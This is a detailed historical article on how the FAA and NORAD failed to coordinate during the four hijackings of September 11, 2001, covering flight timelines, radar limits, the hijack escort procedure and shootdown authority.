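# FAA–NORAD coordination failures and shootdown authority on September 11, 2001

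## The four hijackings and the agencies that watched the sky

On the morning of September 11, 2001, nineteen members of the militant group al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners in the eastern United States. They flew two into the towers of the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US military, just outside Washington. The fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field after its passengers fought back. Almost three thousand people died. The attacks lasted 109 minutes, from the first assault on a crew to the last crash, and two organizations had to respond together in that time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the US civil agency that runs air traffic control, and in 2001 it led the government's response to hijackings. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) is the joint US–Canadian military command that defends the continent's airspace.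 NORAD had fighters but did not follow domestic flights, so it relied on the FAA to tell it when a flight was in trouble.

The FAA mostly did not tell NORAD about the hijackings in time. All four took place in the area of one NORAD unit, the Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS) in Rome, New York. NEADS had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacking before the plane struck its target, and no advance notice that the other three planes had been hijacked. This is the central finding of *We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of the 9/11 Commission's July 2004 report. The nine minutes are rounded. *The First 109 Minutes* (Jones, 2011), a history of the Air Force's part in the day, puts the first crash fifteen seconds earlier than the Commission does, which reduces the notice to a little over eight and a half minutes but does not change the overall account.

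The Commission's times for the four flights are these (all Eastern Daylight Time, morning):

| Flight | Route | Takeoff | Likely takeover | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | Boston–Los Angeles | 7:59 | 8:14 or shortly after | 8:46:40, North Tower |
| United 175 | Boston–Los Angeles | 8:14 | 8:42–8:46 | 9:03:11, South Tower |
| American 77 | Washington Dulles–Los Angeles | 8:20 | 8:51–8:54 | 9:37:46, Pentagon |
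| United 93 | Newark–San Francisco | 8:42 | 9:28 | 10:03:11, Shanksville, Pennsylvania |

The takeover times are mostly inferred from the last normal radio call on each flight and from phone calls by flight attendants and passengers. United 93's is the most certain, because controllers heard the struggle in the cockpit over the radio.

The hijackers had chosen flights due to leave within 25 minutes of one another, and the first three hijackings overlapped. The attack on United 175 began in the last few minutes of American 11's flight, and the attack on American 77 began while United 175 was still in the air. People on the ground had about 20 minutes at most between the takeover of United 175 and its impact, and about 45 minutes for American 77. Heavy traffic at Newark held United 93 on the ground until 8:42, more than 25 minutes after its normal takeoff time, and its hijackers waited another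 46 minutes to attack. By then both towers had been burning for nearly half an hour.

These times rest more on recordings than on memory. The Commission's staff worked from tapes of controllers and NEADS personnel, logs, radar data, and interviews with the people involved. According to the 9/11 Commission's *911Report Notes*, FAA specialists certified the agency's tapes against Universal Coordinated Time, and the NEADS recordings carried time stamps accurate to the Naval Observatory's clock. Farmer (2011), in *Prefatory Note to the 2011 Rutgers Law Review Publication*, recalled that the Commission heard early testimony that no tapes existed, and that the staff team he led had to persuade the commissioners to use their subpoena power to obtain them. The team's longer account, a monograph built around the recordings, was still a draft when the Commission's term ended, and the law review published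 it with the audio in 2011. Most of the roughly 1,700 audiovisual items in the Commission's files are cassettes of air traffic control, according to the National Archives' *9/11 Commission FAQs*.

Small corrections to the timeline continued until the final report. The 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a staff statement from June 2004, puts United 175's impact with the South Tower at 9:03:02, nine seconds earlier than the final report does. The main correction was to the first official timelines, which listed warnings that the military never received. General Ralph Eberhart, who commanded NORAD, accepted the Commission's version in a March 2004 letter to the Commission, Jones reports.

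### How the FAA divided the sky

A controller's job is to keep aircraft a safe distance apart, and the FAA organized itself around that job. Controllers in the airport tower handle a takeoff. At large airports they quickly pass the plane to approach controllers, who manage the crowded airspace around the city. About 30 miles out, the approach controllers hand it to one of 22 regional FAA centers, which control aircraft en route. Each center divides a large block of airspace into sectors and assigns a controller to each. The Indianapolis controller handling American 77 that morning had fourteen other planes in his sector.

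The centers answered to regional offices, which answered to FAA headquarters in Washington, where an operations center received reports of accidents and hijackings. The Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, was outside this chain. It oversaw traffic nationwide, dealt directly with the centers, and was concerned day to day with congestion. A center with a serious problem could therefore report it to its regional office or to Herndon, neither of which was part of the military. Most centers had a civilian employee whose duties included liaison with NORAD, but this was for occasions such as training exercises.

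Four centers handled most of what happened to the hijacked flights: Boston, New York, Indianapolis and Cleveland. They often received information and made decisions independently of each other, and the 9/11 Commission stresses that what Boston Center knew was not necessarily known at the other three, in Herndon or at headquarters. The reporting lines made this worse. Boston Center dealt with the FAA's New England Region, while Indianapolis Center's next higher office was the Great Lakes Region, as Miles Kara, who investigated the air defense response for the Commission, notes in *9-11*. Reports from Boston and Indianapolis therefore went up separate chains, and nobody was sure to have both until they reached the top. When American 77 vanished from his screen, the Indianapolis controller did not know that hijackers had seized other planes that morning. He reasonably concluded from what he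 knew that the plane had suffered a massive electrical or mechanical failure and was lost.

An aircraft could also cross from one center's airspace into another's without a handoff. Washington Center routinely handed American 77 to Indianapolis Center at about 8:40. Half an hour later, the hijacked plane crossed back into Washington Center's airspace with no controller tracking it.

The FAA's organization was only partly to blame. Hijackers had not taken several planes at once anywhere in the world for more than 30 years, and had never done so in the United States. The FAA's planners considered bombs the main threat to airliners. Separate centers can handle one plane in trouble well enough, because the center handling the plane has most of the facts. On September 11, somebody had to combine reports from different centers to see the most important fact, that several planes were in trouble.

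### Transponders and primary radar

Controllers at the centers follow airliners mainly by transponder, a device on the aircraft that sends out its altitude and a code identifying it. The law required one on every plane flying above 10,000 feet. The controller's screen shows the plane as a target labeled with its flight and altitude.

Primary radar is the older and cruder method. A ground station sends out a pulse and picks up the echo from whatever the pulse hits. The echo shows where an object is, but not which aircraft it is or how high it is flying. Center controllers depended so heavily on transponders that they usually left primary echoes off their screens, although they could change the settings to show them. Approach controllers near airports, who deal with a wider mix of low-flying aircraft, often used both primary echoes and transponder signals.

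Radar can still detect an airliner after its transponder is switched off. *Section 5. Surveillance Systems*, part of an FAA manual, explains that the strength of a radar echo depends on the amount of reflecting surface, so a big jet is a fairly good target. But the plane loses its label, and to find it again a controller has to turn on the primary display, look in the right area, and work out which unlabeled dot is the plane. Without its altitude, the controller also cannot easily tell which other planes are in its way.

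Hijackers switched off the transponder on American 11 at 8:21, on American 77 at 8:56 and on United 93 at 9:41. On United 175 they left it running but changed the code twice within a minute at 8:47, so the plane was no longer transmitting the code that controllers had assigned to it. The Cleveland controller was able to follow United 93 on primary radar because he knew what he was looking for. He found the plane's echo, checked its position against sightings from other pilots, and tracked it as it turned east and then south.

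FAA radar equipment detected American 77 continuously from the moment its transponder stopped transmitting. But for 8 minutes and 13 seconds none of that information appeared on the screens at Indianapolis Center, partly because of the way the software processed radar data and partly because primary radar coverage in that area was poor. The plane turned around during the gap. When its echo reappeared at 9:05, it was east of its last known position, while the controller and two managers were searching to the west and southwest, along the route it should have flown. The managers did not ask other controllers in the building to turn on their primary radar displays and help. The plane flew toward Washington unnoticed for 36 minutes, until approach controllers at Dulles airport saw an unidentified echo moving east at high speed at 9:32.

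The military had some of the same information but understood it no better. Kara describes a later analysis by an Air Force radar squadron, which established that the radars serving NEADS had also picked up American 77 again, as an echo with no transponder signal, at about the time Indianapolis Center was reporting it lost. Nobody at NEADS had been told to look for it.

### NORAD's chain and its fourteen fighters

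NORAD divided the continent into three regions: Alaska, Canada and the continental United States. Major General Larry Arnold commanded the continental region from its headquarters at Tyndall Air Force Base, near Panama City, Florida. He reported to Eberhart at NORAD headquarters in Colorado Springs, Colorado. Three sectors reported to the continental region, including NEADS, which Colonel Robert Marr commanded. Major Kevin Nasypany, the mission crew commander that day, ran the radar and weapons crews on the NEADS operations floor.

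The sector in Rome, New York, at the bottom of this chain, had radar scopes. The region's operations floor in Florida had none and followed events through phone calls, computer chat, and terminals showing tracks that staff had entered by hand. NORAD's operations center in Colorado had no direct radar feed either, so the generals depended on the sector for any information about a plane's position.

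Canada and the United States created NORAD in the late 1950s to stop Soviet bombers coming over the North Pole, and it kept looking outward after the bombers had ceased to be much of a threat. This outward focus was NORAD's own interpretation of its job. The agreement in force in 2001 gave it the task of "aerospace control," defined as surveillance and control of the airspace of both countries, with no distinction between threats from abroad and threats from inside. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Return of NORAD* (2002), the command treated domestic airliners as "friendly by origin," and its radars formed a "fence" facing away from the country, separate from the civilian radars that covered the interior. NORAD's planners had considered terrorists using aircraft as weapons, and had run exercises on it in the late 1990s, but they assumed the plane would come from overseas,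 which would leave time to identify it and send up fighters.

Those fighters waited at alert sites, bases where armed, fueled planes stood ready to scramble (take off immediately when ordered). NORAD had about 1,200 interceptors in 1960 and about 300 by the mid-1970s, as the Soviet Union shifted from bombers to missiles and budgets tightened. The 9/11 Commission puts the Cold War peak at 26 alert sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, written during the Cold War, lists 31, two of them in Canada, and a retired general who had run the Air National Guard remembered well over a hundred. These counts may cover different years or different kinds of base, but the sources agree that the number fell.

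By 1994 there were 14 alert sites in the United States, and the government was debating whether to keep a dedicated force at all. *Continental Air Defense* (1994), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, recommended eliminating the force or cutting it sharply to save up to $370 million a year. The Soviet threat had largely gone. Over four years the alert fighters had scrambled 1,518 times, about 15 times per site per year, mostly to inspect unidentified planes or help aircraft in distress. Fewer than 7 percent of those flights involved suspected drug smugglers. GAO proposed giving the alert duty instead to ordinary fighter squadrons, which flew newer planes from about 50 bases. The Defense Department objected that two simultaneous wars could send all of those squadrons overseas and leave none at home. The dedicated force remained but continued to shrink.

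On September 11, seven sites remained around the coasts, each with two fighters on alert, for a total of fourteen in the continental United States. Some of NORAD's commanders had worried that this was too few. It is hard to say how much the cuts hurt the response that morning. With more sites, some fighters might have had a shorter distance to fly, but NEADS could not send a pilot after a plane it did not know was hijacked. Jones gives this as at least part of the reason no fighter intercepted the last three hijacked planes.

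NEADS could call on two of the seven sites. Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, had two F-15s on alert, and Langley Air Force Base in Hampton, Virginia, had two F-16s. The military had many other fighters around the country, but they did not belong to NORAD, and their units would have needed time to arm them and find crews.

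## The hijacking procedure in force that morning

The written rules required an FAA center that wanted a fighter from Otis or Langley to request it through Washington. Two documents set out most of this process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Aircraft Piracy (Hijacking) and Destruction of Derelict Airborne Objects* (2001) is an instruction to military commanders, dated June 1, 2001 and numbered CJCSI 3610.01A. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Special Military Operations* (1998), or Order 7610.4J, has a chapter on escorting hijacked aircraft. The FAA issued an updated version in July 2001, and according to Jones its escort procedures mirrored the military instruction. A separate FAA order told controllers how to recognize and report a hijacking.

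### From the cockpit to the fighter base

Pieced together from these orders and from the later accounts by the 9/11 Commission and Jones, the chain had fifteen handoffs:

1. The pilot tells the controller about the hijacking, by radio or by setting the transponder to 7500, the universal code for a hijacking in progress.
2. The controller checks the code with the pilot and tells a supervisor.
3. The supervisor tells the manager in charge of the center.
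4. The center calls its regional operations center.
5. The regional operations center calls FAA headquarters in Washington.
6. Headquarters staff alert the hijack coordinator, who is the director of the FAA's Office of Civil Aviation Security or a stand-in.
7. The hijack coordinator calls the National Military Command Center (NMCC), the Pentagon operations room that links national leaders to military commands, and asks for an escort.
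8. The NMCC finds out whether NORAD has suitable fighters and sends the request to the Office of the Secretary of Defense.
9. The secretary's office sends its approval back to the NMCC.
10. The NMCC passes the order to NORAD headquarters in Colorado.
11. NORAD headquarters passes it to the continental region in Florida.
12. The region passes it to the sector, which for all four hijackings would have been NEADS.
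13. The sector orders a fighter unit to launch.
14. The NMCC tells the hijack coordinator which squadron has the job and where it is, and authorizes the FAA to deal with it directly.
15. The hijack coordinator passes this on to the center.

The center and the sector could then talk to each other about the plane. The number of steps depends on how one divides them, and some could overlap. At a hearing in June 2004, the staff of the 9/11 Commission showed the chain on what the speaker called a "complicated chart."

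FAA staff also had five separate procedures for notifying the Defense Department of a hijacked or suspicious aircraft, according to Zinser (2006), *Results of OIG Investigation of 9/11 Commission Staff Referral*. Todd Zinser, then acting inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, was mainly investigating whether FAA officials had lied about the notification times. Three of the procedures were for the FAA's air traffic division. The other two were for the staffs of the deputy administrator and of Civil Aviation Security, who shared responsibility for hijackings with that division. All five took an indirect route from the controller to the military. Zinser did not report that anyone lost time on September 11 by choosing the wrong procedure. He was concerned about future confusion, because four of the five were still in effect in 2006 alongside a newer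 policy.

### An escort five miles behind

The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction put the FAA in charge throughout a hijacking. It gave the agency's administrator "exclusive responsibility to direct law enforcement activity" and limited the military to helping on request. When a request came, the officer running the NMCC was supposed to ask whether the police or a commercial supplier could reasonably provide the help instead.

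The Federal Aviation Administration order gave an escort fighter three tasks: follow the hijacked plane, report anything unusual, and assist search and rescue if needed. Controllers were to direct the fighter to "a position 5 miles directly behind the hijacked aircraft," approaching from the rear so that nobody on the hijacked plane would see it. They were to talk to the fighter pilot on a different frequency so that the hijackers would not overhear. The control tower would tell the pilot that this was a hijack escort mission and ask for an armament safety check.

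When a hijacked plane descended to land at an airport in the continental United States, the escort fighter was not to follow it into the approach controllers' airspace. The fighter was to wait at a set altitude and location for further instructions. On September 11 this rule would have kept a fighter away from any hijacked plane that controllers thought was landing, and a New York approach controller briefly thought United 175 was heading for a small airport.

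The instruction also barred military personnel from taking part in a search, seizure or arrest, and from using military aircraft "as platforms for gunfire or the use of other weapons against suspected hijackers." This was a law enforcement rule that treated hijackers as criminals to arrest once they were on the ground, and it did not cover an airliner used as a weapon. Officials understood before 2001 that an order to shoot down an airliner would have to come from the president or the secretary of defense, but neither the instruction nor the FAA's escort chapter had a procedure for requesting one. The instruction's section on destroying airborne objects covered only unmanned ones such as balloons, kites, rockets and drones, and destroying even a stray balloon normally required the secretary's approval.

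Some of the people who would have flown or launched these escorts had doubts about them. Jones quotes the commander of a base that launched fighters on September 11, who recalled a standing joke that an escort's real purpose was "plotting the wreckage."

### The exception for immediate responses

The instruction has an exception to the fifteen steps, which, read literally, would have kept every fighter on the ground until the secretary's office replied. The NMCC was to send requests to the secretary "with the exception of immediate responses as authorized by reference d." Reference d is the Department of Defense's 1997 directive *Military Assistance to Civil Authorities*, which covers all kinds of military help to civilian agencies, including during disasters and riots. It defines an immediate response as any immediate action a commander takes to save lives, prevent suffering or limit great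 damage to property "under imminently serious conditions."

In such an emergency, a civilian official could orally ask any military command for help and submit the written request later. The commander could act at once but had to report up the chain as soon as was practical, so the secretary might learn of the response only afterwards.

A commander at NEADS or in Florida who got an urgent call about a hijacked airliner could therefore probably have launched fighters to find and follow it, and sought approval while they were in the air. General Arnold, who commanded the continental region, handled the first launch on September 11 in much this way, though he may not have had the directive in mind. The commander's authority is uncertain because the directive does not say how the exception applies to hijackings, and because it reserves to the secretary all responses to terrorism and all support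 that will result in the use of lethal force. But it also states that nothing in it prevents a commander from using the immediate response authority. These provisions are hard to reconcile when the emergency is an act of terrorism.

The most natural reading is that a commander could send a fighter after a hijacked plane on his own authority but could not order its pilot to fire. A lawyer could argue that the words about saving lives also covered shooting, but that would strain them, because the secretary controlled lethal support and the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction banned gunfire with no exception for emergencies.

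The exception was also weak in practice because only the military's rules mentioned it. The escort chapter in the Federal Aviation Administration order sent requests through the hijack coordinator and the NMCC, with no shortcut for emergencies, so a center manager would not have learned from it that he could call the nearest air base. The order's foreword did give him some cover for doing so, since it told staff to "exercise their best judgment" where no specific procedure applied. On September 11, Boston Center's managers skipped the chain and called the military themselves.

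### Did the June 2001 revision take away commanders' authority?

The instruction has attracted suspicion because it was issued just over three months before the attacks. The blogger Larson, for example, argues that guidelines in effect since 1986 had allowed escort fighters to launch on decisions made at intermediate levels, and that the June revision extended the need for approval "yet further down." If that were right, the Pentagon would have taken away its commanders' freedom to act shortly before they needed it.

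The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction includes a summary of what was new in it. There are four items:

- Unmanned vehicles joined the list of possible derelict objects.
- An enclosure on the legal basis for responding to hijackings came out, and a reference took its place.
- In various places "NORAD" replaced the abbreviation for the command's US element.
- The FAA's Order 7610.4J became one of the listed references.

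None of these has anything to do with who approves a request or what a commander may do without approval.

The Joint Staff wrote this summary, so someone who already distrusts the Pentagon may not find it convincing, but the rest of the record fits it. The exception for immediate responses appears three times in the June 2001 text, and Larson's own quotation from the instruction includes it. The directive that defines the exception, and that reserves lethal support to the secretary, dates from February 1997. The guidance had also changed since 1986. The version that the Pentagon replaced in 2001, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Aircraft Piracy (Hijacking) and Destruction of Derelict Airborne Objects* (1997), had replaced guidance from 1992. Jones concludes that the 1993 procedures went through only minor revisions before the attacks. In 1993, when NEADS last dealt with a real hijacking, it did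 not send up fighters until the White House agreed.

### Three assumptions and the case that supported them

The 9/11 Commission found that the procedure rested on three assumptions: the hijacked plane would be easy to identify and would not try to disappear; there would be time for the problem to go through the FAA's and NORAD's chains of command; and the hijacking would take the traditional form, with no plan to crash the plane into something. The Commission judged the procedure "unsuited in every respect" for what happened on September 11.

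The wording of the orders reflects these assumptions throughout. Under the FAA order, staff must make every attempt to have the hijacked plane transmit code 7500 so that NORAD can track it more easily, which presumes a cooperative pilot and a working transponder. When a center reports a plane's position to the military, it is supposed to include the altitude, which controllers cannot read from a primary radar echo. The military instruction has a paragraph on hijackings to Cuba, which presumes a hijacker who wants to reach a destination. It allows the escort to turn back south of 24 degrees north to stay out of Cuban airspace.

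Experience gave them good reason to. The most recent hijacking to require coordination between controllers, FAA management and the military, which Jones describes in detail, had taken place on February 11, 1993. Nebiu Demeke, a twenty-year-old Ethiopian, took over Lufthansa Flight 592 soon after it left Frankfurt for Cairo and Addis Ababa with 94 passengers and 10 crew on board. He carried a starter's pistol that looked like a semiautomatic, and he made the pilot refuel in Hanover and fly to New York.

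NEADS heard about the hijacking from the television or radio news. Robert Marr, who would command the sector in 2001, was working in its operations section. He told the FAA's representatives that they needed to request military help through their own chain, and warned his superiors to expect a request. Later the White House called, and Marr explained why the flight needed an air defense response. The White House at first opposed involving NEADS, but called back several hours later and authorized it. Two F-15s took off from Otis, followed by two F-16s from Atlantic City. The F-15s met the airliner off eastern Canada and stayed about ten miles behind it, out of sight, closing to about five miles as it neared New York. They flew past at low altitude as it landed at Kennedy airport, then circled while negotiators talked to Demeke, who surrendered peacefully to the FBI. The hijacking had lasted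 eleven and a half hours and covered 5,600 miles.

All three assumptions held. The pilot stayed at the controls and the plane stayed visible, there were hours to spare, and the hijacker wanted to arrive alive. This would have given an official reviewing the procedure in the 1990s decent evidence that it worked.

It also showed how slow the procedure was. Marr later recalled that it took more than six hours to get the first fighter behind the plane, over three times as long as the whole attack on September 11. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because the airliner had to cross an ocean before fighters from Massachusetts could reach it, but several hours also passed between the White House's refusal and its approval. The delay did no harm, since the plane was still far away. An officer at the far end of the chain had also heard the news and told the FAA to ask him for help, so the request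 had not simply come up from below. A review in 1993 might have identified both problems, but the good outcome gave officials little reason to hold one.

Others involved in the Lufthansa response were also on duty with Marr eight years later. Timothy Duffy, one of the two Otis pilots who had followed the Lufthansa flight, led the first pair of fighters into the air. James Fox, formerly a weapons controller, was now the senior director of the weapons section, and Joe McCain had moved from identifying aircraft to assisting the mission crew commander. NEADS had about as much experience with hijackings as an American air defense unit could have, but only with hijackings like the Lufthansa one.

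### What NORAD and the FAA practiced

Training reinforced the assumptions. McCain told interviewers that the 1993 hijacking had been "very easy" to handle because NEADS practiced for that kind of case every week. NORAD's exercises on aircraft used as weapons assumed the plane would come from overseas, and most focused on the risk that it would deliver a weapon of mass destruction. According to the 9/11 Commission, NORAD saw cruise missiles as the main threat.

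The FAA's courses taught controllers to expect confirmation of a hijacking from the pilot. According to Jones, the pilot could say outright that there was a hijacking or use a code word in a radio call, such as "trip" for the plane's course. He could also set the transponder to 7500, which would make the word "HIJACK" flash beside the flight on a screen at the center. Controllers practiced the steps for alerting the military but apparently never had to practice an intercept, which means bringing two aircraft together instead of keeping them apart. The airlines trained their crews on the same model. A senior American Airlines pilot said they had understood hijackers to be terrorists who "wanted to come out of the thing alive."

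In the spring of 2001 the FAA's security office sent airlines and airports a CD-ROM briefing on threats to aviation that raised the possibility of a suicide hijacking. The briefing said that a hijacker who wanted to die in a spectacular explosion would probably prefer a domestic flight. The office set the idea aside because it had "no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction." That may have been a fair statement of the intelligence it had, but it was a weak basis for keeping a procedure with no alternative for a hijacker who intended suicide. The FAA's training for controllers never included that case.

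The assumption about time was the most fragile of the three because it depended on the other two. A hijacker who wants to negotiate has to keep the plane flying or land it, so officials have hours to pass messages. If he wants to crash it, they have only until it reaches the target. Jones thinks the commissioners were probably right that following the procedure on September 11 would not have made an intercept more likely.

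The procedure also depended on someone knowing that a plane had been hijacked. The FAA's escort chapter applied to a "confirmed hijacked aircraft," but neither it nor the military instruction explained how to confirm a hijacking. A separate order for controllers partly filled this gap by requiring them to treat a situation as an emergency when in doubt. But that order relied on the pilot to supply the information controllers needed to act, and its section on hijackings covered only cases where the pilot sent the hijack code. On September 11 the hijackers quickly killed or disabled the pilots on all four planes.

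Controllers had to work from indirect signs, which suggested problems other than a hijacking. Planes often lost radio contact and sometimes drifted off course. Losing the transponder signal was less common. Losing both radio and transponder was rare and alarming, but a controller would normally have taken it for a crash or a catastrophic equipment failure. Controllers usually kept calling the plane, then tried the airline and other pilots nearby. This could take five minutes or more, and they raised a wider alarm only when it failed.

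## When the FAA knew of each hijacking and when the military was told

For about eleven minutes, controllers at Boston Center treated American 11 as a plane with a broken radio. At 8:13:47 the controller told the pilots to climb to 35,000 feet and got no answer. He kept calling on the ordinary frequency and then the emergency frequency. At 8:17:59 a brief sound, possibly a scream, came over the center's radio from an unknown source. (These times come from an FAA chronology compiled on September 17, 2001, which Zinser attached to his findings.) When the transponder signal stopped at 8:21, the controller told his supervisor that something was seriously wrong. Neither suspected a hijacking, and the supervisor told him to follow the procedure for a plane without a radio. Another controller asked the crew of American 269 to contact the airline about the silent flight. According to Kara's reconstruction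 in *9-11*, the exchange was calm enough that the controller also asked the crew for their projected speed.

The airline already had better information from Betty Ong, a flight attendant in the coach cabin, who told an American Airlines reservations office by phone at 8:19, "I think we're getting hijacked." Her report reached the airline's operations center in Texas at 8:21, but according to the 9/11 Commission nobody there contacted Boston Center about the flight until 8:29. A prompt call could have alerted the FAA about five minutes sooner.

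At 8:24:38 one of the hijackers tried to address the passengers but broadcast to air traffic control by mistake: "We have some planes. Just stay quiet, and you'll be okay." The controller could not make out the words. Within seconds he heard a second transmission warning everyone not to move, and he then knew it was a hijacking.

Boston Center's managers reported the hijacking to the Command Center at 8:28. At 8:32 the Command Center told the operations center at FAA headquarters, where security staff had just begun discussing the flight with the New England regional office. Headquarters therefore had the news in under eight minutes, which is quick for an organization with so many layers. Under the written procedure, the hijack coordinator should then have called the NMCC to ask for an escort, but nobody did. The NMCC learned of the hijacking at about 9:00, when one of its own officers phoned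 the FAA for information about the crash in New York, and even then the NMCC and the FAA did not discuss launching fighters. The FAA's administrator, Jane Garvey, and her acting deputy, Monte Belger, saw on television that a plane had crashed before anyone told them of a confirmed hijacking.

NEADS got its warning because Boston Center's managers also contacted the military directly. At 8:34 they asked the FAA's approach control facility on Cape Cod, on the Otis base, to notify the military. They also tried the alert site at Atlantic City, not knowing that it no longer served as one. At 8:37:52 they reached NEADS, where the person who answered asked whether this was real or an exercise.

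Thirteen minutes had passed since the controller recognized the hijacking. The center took about nine of them to start trying to reach the military, and nearly four more to find the right people. A call to NEADS at 8:25 would have come almost 22 minutes before the crash. Still, the managers' decision to break the rules worked far better than following them would have, since the official request never came.

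### United 175 and the overloaded center

The crew of United 175 helped look for American 11 before hijackers attacked their own plane. At about 8:38 Boston Center asked the pilots whether they could see the other jet. They could, and the controller turned them 30 degrees to the right to keep clear of it. They checked in with New York Center at 8:40. A minute later they reported a suspicious transmission they had heard while leaving Boston, in which someone told everyone to stay seated. They had waited until they changed centers to mention it. This report was the crew's last message, and the New York controller made sure his operations manager got it.

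The same controller, David Bottiglia, was also tracking American 11. When it disappeared from his radar at 8:46, he kept searching for it, unaware that it had crashed. The code changes on United 175 came seconds later. The center's computers did not match either new code to the flight, so its identifying label was no longer attached to its radar echo. Bottiglia noticed at 8:51. He told the Commission's staff that he first attributed the new code to human or mechanical error and became alarmed when he saw that the altitude had changed too, according to *5.1 FAA Awareness*, the chapter on United 175 in the staff's monograph. At 8:53, after several unanswered calls, he told another controller that "we may have a hijack." He then spent several minutes handing off his other flights and clearing traffic. At about the same time, a controller steered a Delta flight away from an unidentified plane,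 and a US Airways crew reported taking evasive action.

Overload explains the five minutes it took to notice the code, but it is a weaker explanation for the next ten. At about 8:55 the controller in charge told the operations manager that she believed United 175 had also been hijacked. Michael McCormick, the center's air traffic manager, said he tried more than once to notify the FAA's Eastern Region. A staff member there told him that the regional managers were discussing a hijacked plane and refused to be disturbed. They were presumably discussing American 11, which had crashed nine minutes earlier.

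Between 9:01 and 9:02, a manager at New York Center told the Command Center that things were "escalating big, big time," that they needed the military, and that other aircraft might be in a similar situation. He was referring to United 175. The 9/11 Commission found no other notice of a second hijacking to the Command Center or FAA headquarters before the second crash. United Airlines had known about the hijacking since 8:52, when a flight attendant phoned an office in San Francisco. A passenger's father in Connecticut also heard from his son at 8:52 and then called his local police.

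New York Center called NEADS at 9:03, about when United 175 hit the South Tower. The center already had the right number and desk, because a specialist at its military desk had obtained them when phoning NEADS about American 11 at 8:49. Kara times that earlier call in *9-11* at one minute and 27 seconds from dial tone to end. The specialist took 28 seconds to dial, and NEADS answered eight seconds later. If someone had made a similar call at 8:55 instead of trying to reach the region, NEADS would have had about seven minutes' warning.

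The sources give three different times for the FAA's notice to NEADS about United 175, none early enough for NEADS to act. The monograph places the call from New York Center at 9:03, based on the NEADS tapes. The NEADS log has 9:05, which the FAA copied into its own chronologies. The summary timeline in the Commission's final report lists only 9:15, when New York Center was telling NEADS that United 175 was the plane that had hit the second tower. The best-supported time for the first notice is 9:03, because a recording is better evidence than a log that busy people kept by hand.

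### "We have some planes"

While New York Center was searching for United 175, Boston Center was still working out what the hijacker on American 11 had said at 8:24:38. Its manager had told a quality assurance specialist to pull the tape and listen closely. At about 9:03, a Boston manager told the New England regional office that the man seemed to have said "we have planes," though his accent left some doubt. When someone on the line asked what the hijackers had, the manager answered, "Planes, as in plural," and then reported that a second plane had just hit the World Trade Center. Boston Center confirmed the wording at 9:05.

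By 9:05, the hijacker's words had been on tape for 40 minutes. When he spoke them, the pilots of United 175 and American 77 still had control of their planes, and United 93 was on the ground at Newark. Raising a national alarm at 8:30 would have been a hard decision, based on one half-heard sentence that might have been a bluff. By 9:05 there was much less doubt, and the obvious step was to warn other crews to guard their cockpits.

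Within minutes of the second crash, Boston Center controllers were radioing a warning to every plane in their airspace. The center's operations manager asked a regional security official whether the airlines could send text messages to planes in flight, and at 9:07 the center asked the Command Center to get a warning to airborne aircraft. Another Boston manager asked again at about 9:15, this time for a message to all the FAA's centers. The Commission found no evidence that the Command Center acted on these requests. One Command Center manager told the Commission's staff that the FAA would never have relayed such a message directly to pilots, but would have informed the airlines, which would then have decided whether to warn their crews.

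This division of labor made some sense, since the airlines had a text link to their cockpits and knew their own flights, but they had even less information than the FAA. The Commission found no evidence that American sent its crews any warning that day. At United, dispatcher Ed Ballinger began on his own initiative at 9:19 to message his 16 transcontinental flights: "Beware any cockpit intrusion." He was still responsible for the other flights and for United 175, and the message did not go to United 93 until 9:23. Captain Jason Dahl replied at 9:26, asking him to confirm it, and the hijackers attacked at 9:28.

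After the second crash, United 93 was the only one of the four planes that a warning could still have helped. Its crew remained in control for 21 minutes after Boston Center's request at 9:07. Because the plane was flying west from Newark, outside Boston's airspace, the pilots did not hear that center's radio warnings. When they reached Cleveland Center's frequency, the controller was discussing New York with other pilots in guarded terms. Dahl's reply suggests the text puzzled him more than it alarmed him. A fuller warning at 9:10 would have given him time to ask questions and prepare, but it might not have kept the hijackers out. FAA rules already required crews to keep the cockpit door locked, and hijackers had got past it on the three other planes.

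### American 77, lost as an accident

Controllers at Indianapolis Center heard no hijacker over the radio. American 77 turned off course at 8:54, and two minutes later it disappeared from the center's radar display for eight minutes. The controllers assumed that the plane had broken down. They took the sensible precaution of clearing other traffic from its planned route, in case it was still flying without a radio or transponder. That route led west, so the precaution drew their attention away from the plane.

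At 9:08 the center's operations manager asked colleagues to alert Air Force search and rescue at Langley to a possible crash. He also asked the West Virginia State Police whether they had any reports of one. According to *6.1 FAA Awareness*, the monograph's chapter on this flight, search and rescue had the news by 9:15. The air defenders first learned that American 77 was missing in a call at 9:34, which the Commission describes as the first notice to the military. By then an Air Force office at Langley, where two of NORAD's alert fighters were based, had known for about nineteen minutes. It had heard of a possible accident, so it presumably had no reason to tell NEADS.

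The FAA was also slow to pass the report about American 77 up its own chain. Indianapolis Center notified the Great Lakes Region at 9:09, but the region did not notify headquarters until 9:24. The Command Center found out sooner, at about 9:16, when an American Airlines representative on the phone about American 11 mentioned that American 77 was lost as well. Executives at American had suspected a hijacking since shortly before 9:10. At 9:12 Renee May, who was on board, phoned her mother to say the plane had been hijacked, and her parents promptly told the airline.

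The Command Center called Indianapolis Center at 9:18, and managers there began to doubt that American 77 had crashed. The Indianapolis operations manager warned his counterpart at Chicago Center of a possible hijacking. By 9:21 the Command Center, several FAA facilities and the airline were looking for the plane and feared it had been hijacked.

American 77 had been in Washington Center's airspace since 9:10. A supervisor there called Indianapolis about the flight at 9:18, as Kara describes in *The Ghosts of 9-11*, and Washington's controllers looked for it, but nobody told them to search for primary targets. Washington Center also did not share what it had learned with the approach controllers at Dulles, Kara writes in the second part of *The Ghosts of 9-11*. The Command Center contacted Dulles itself at 9:21 and told the controllers to search for primary targets. They found American 77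 at 9:32.

Neither the Command Center nor headquarters sent the same instruction to all the surrounding centers, which was probably the most damaging omission in the search. The Dulles controllers found the plane once they knew what to look for, although it may have come within their range only shortly before they saw it.

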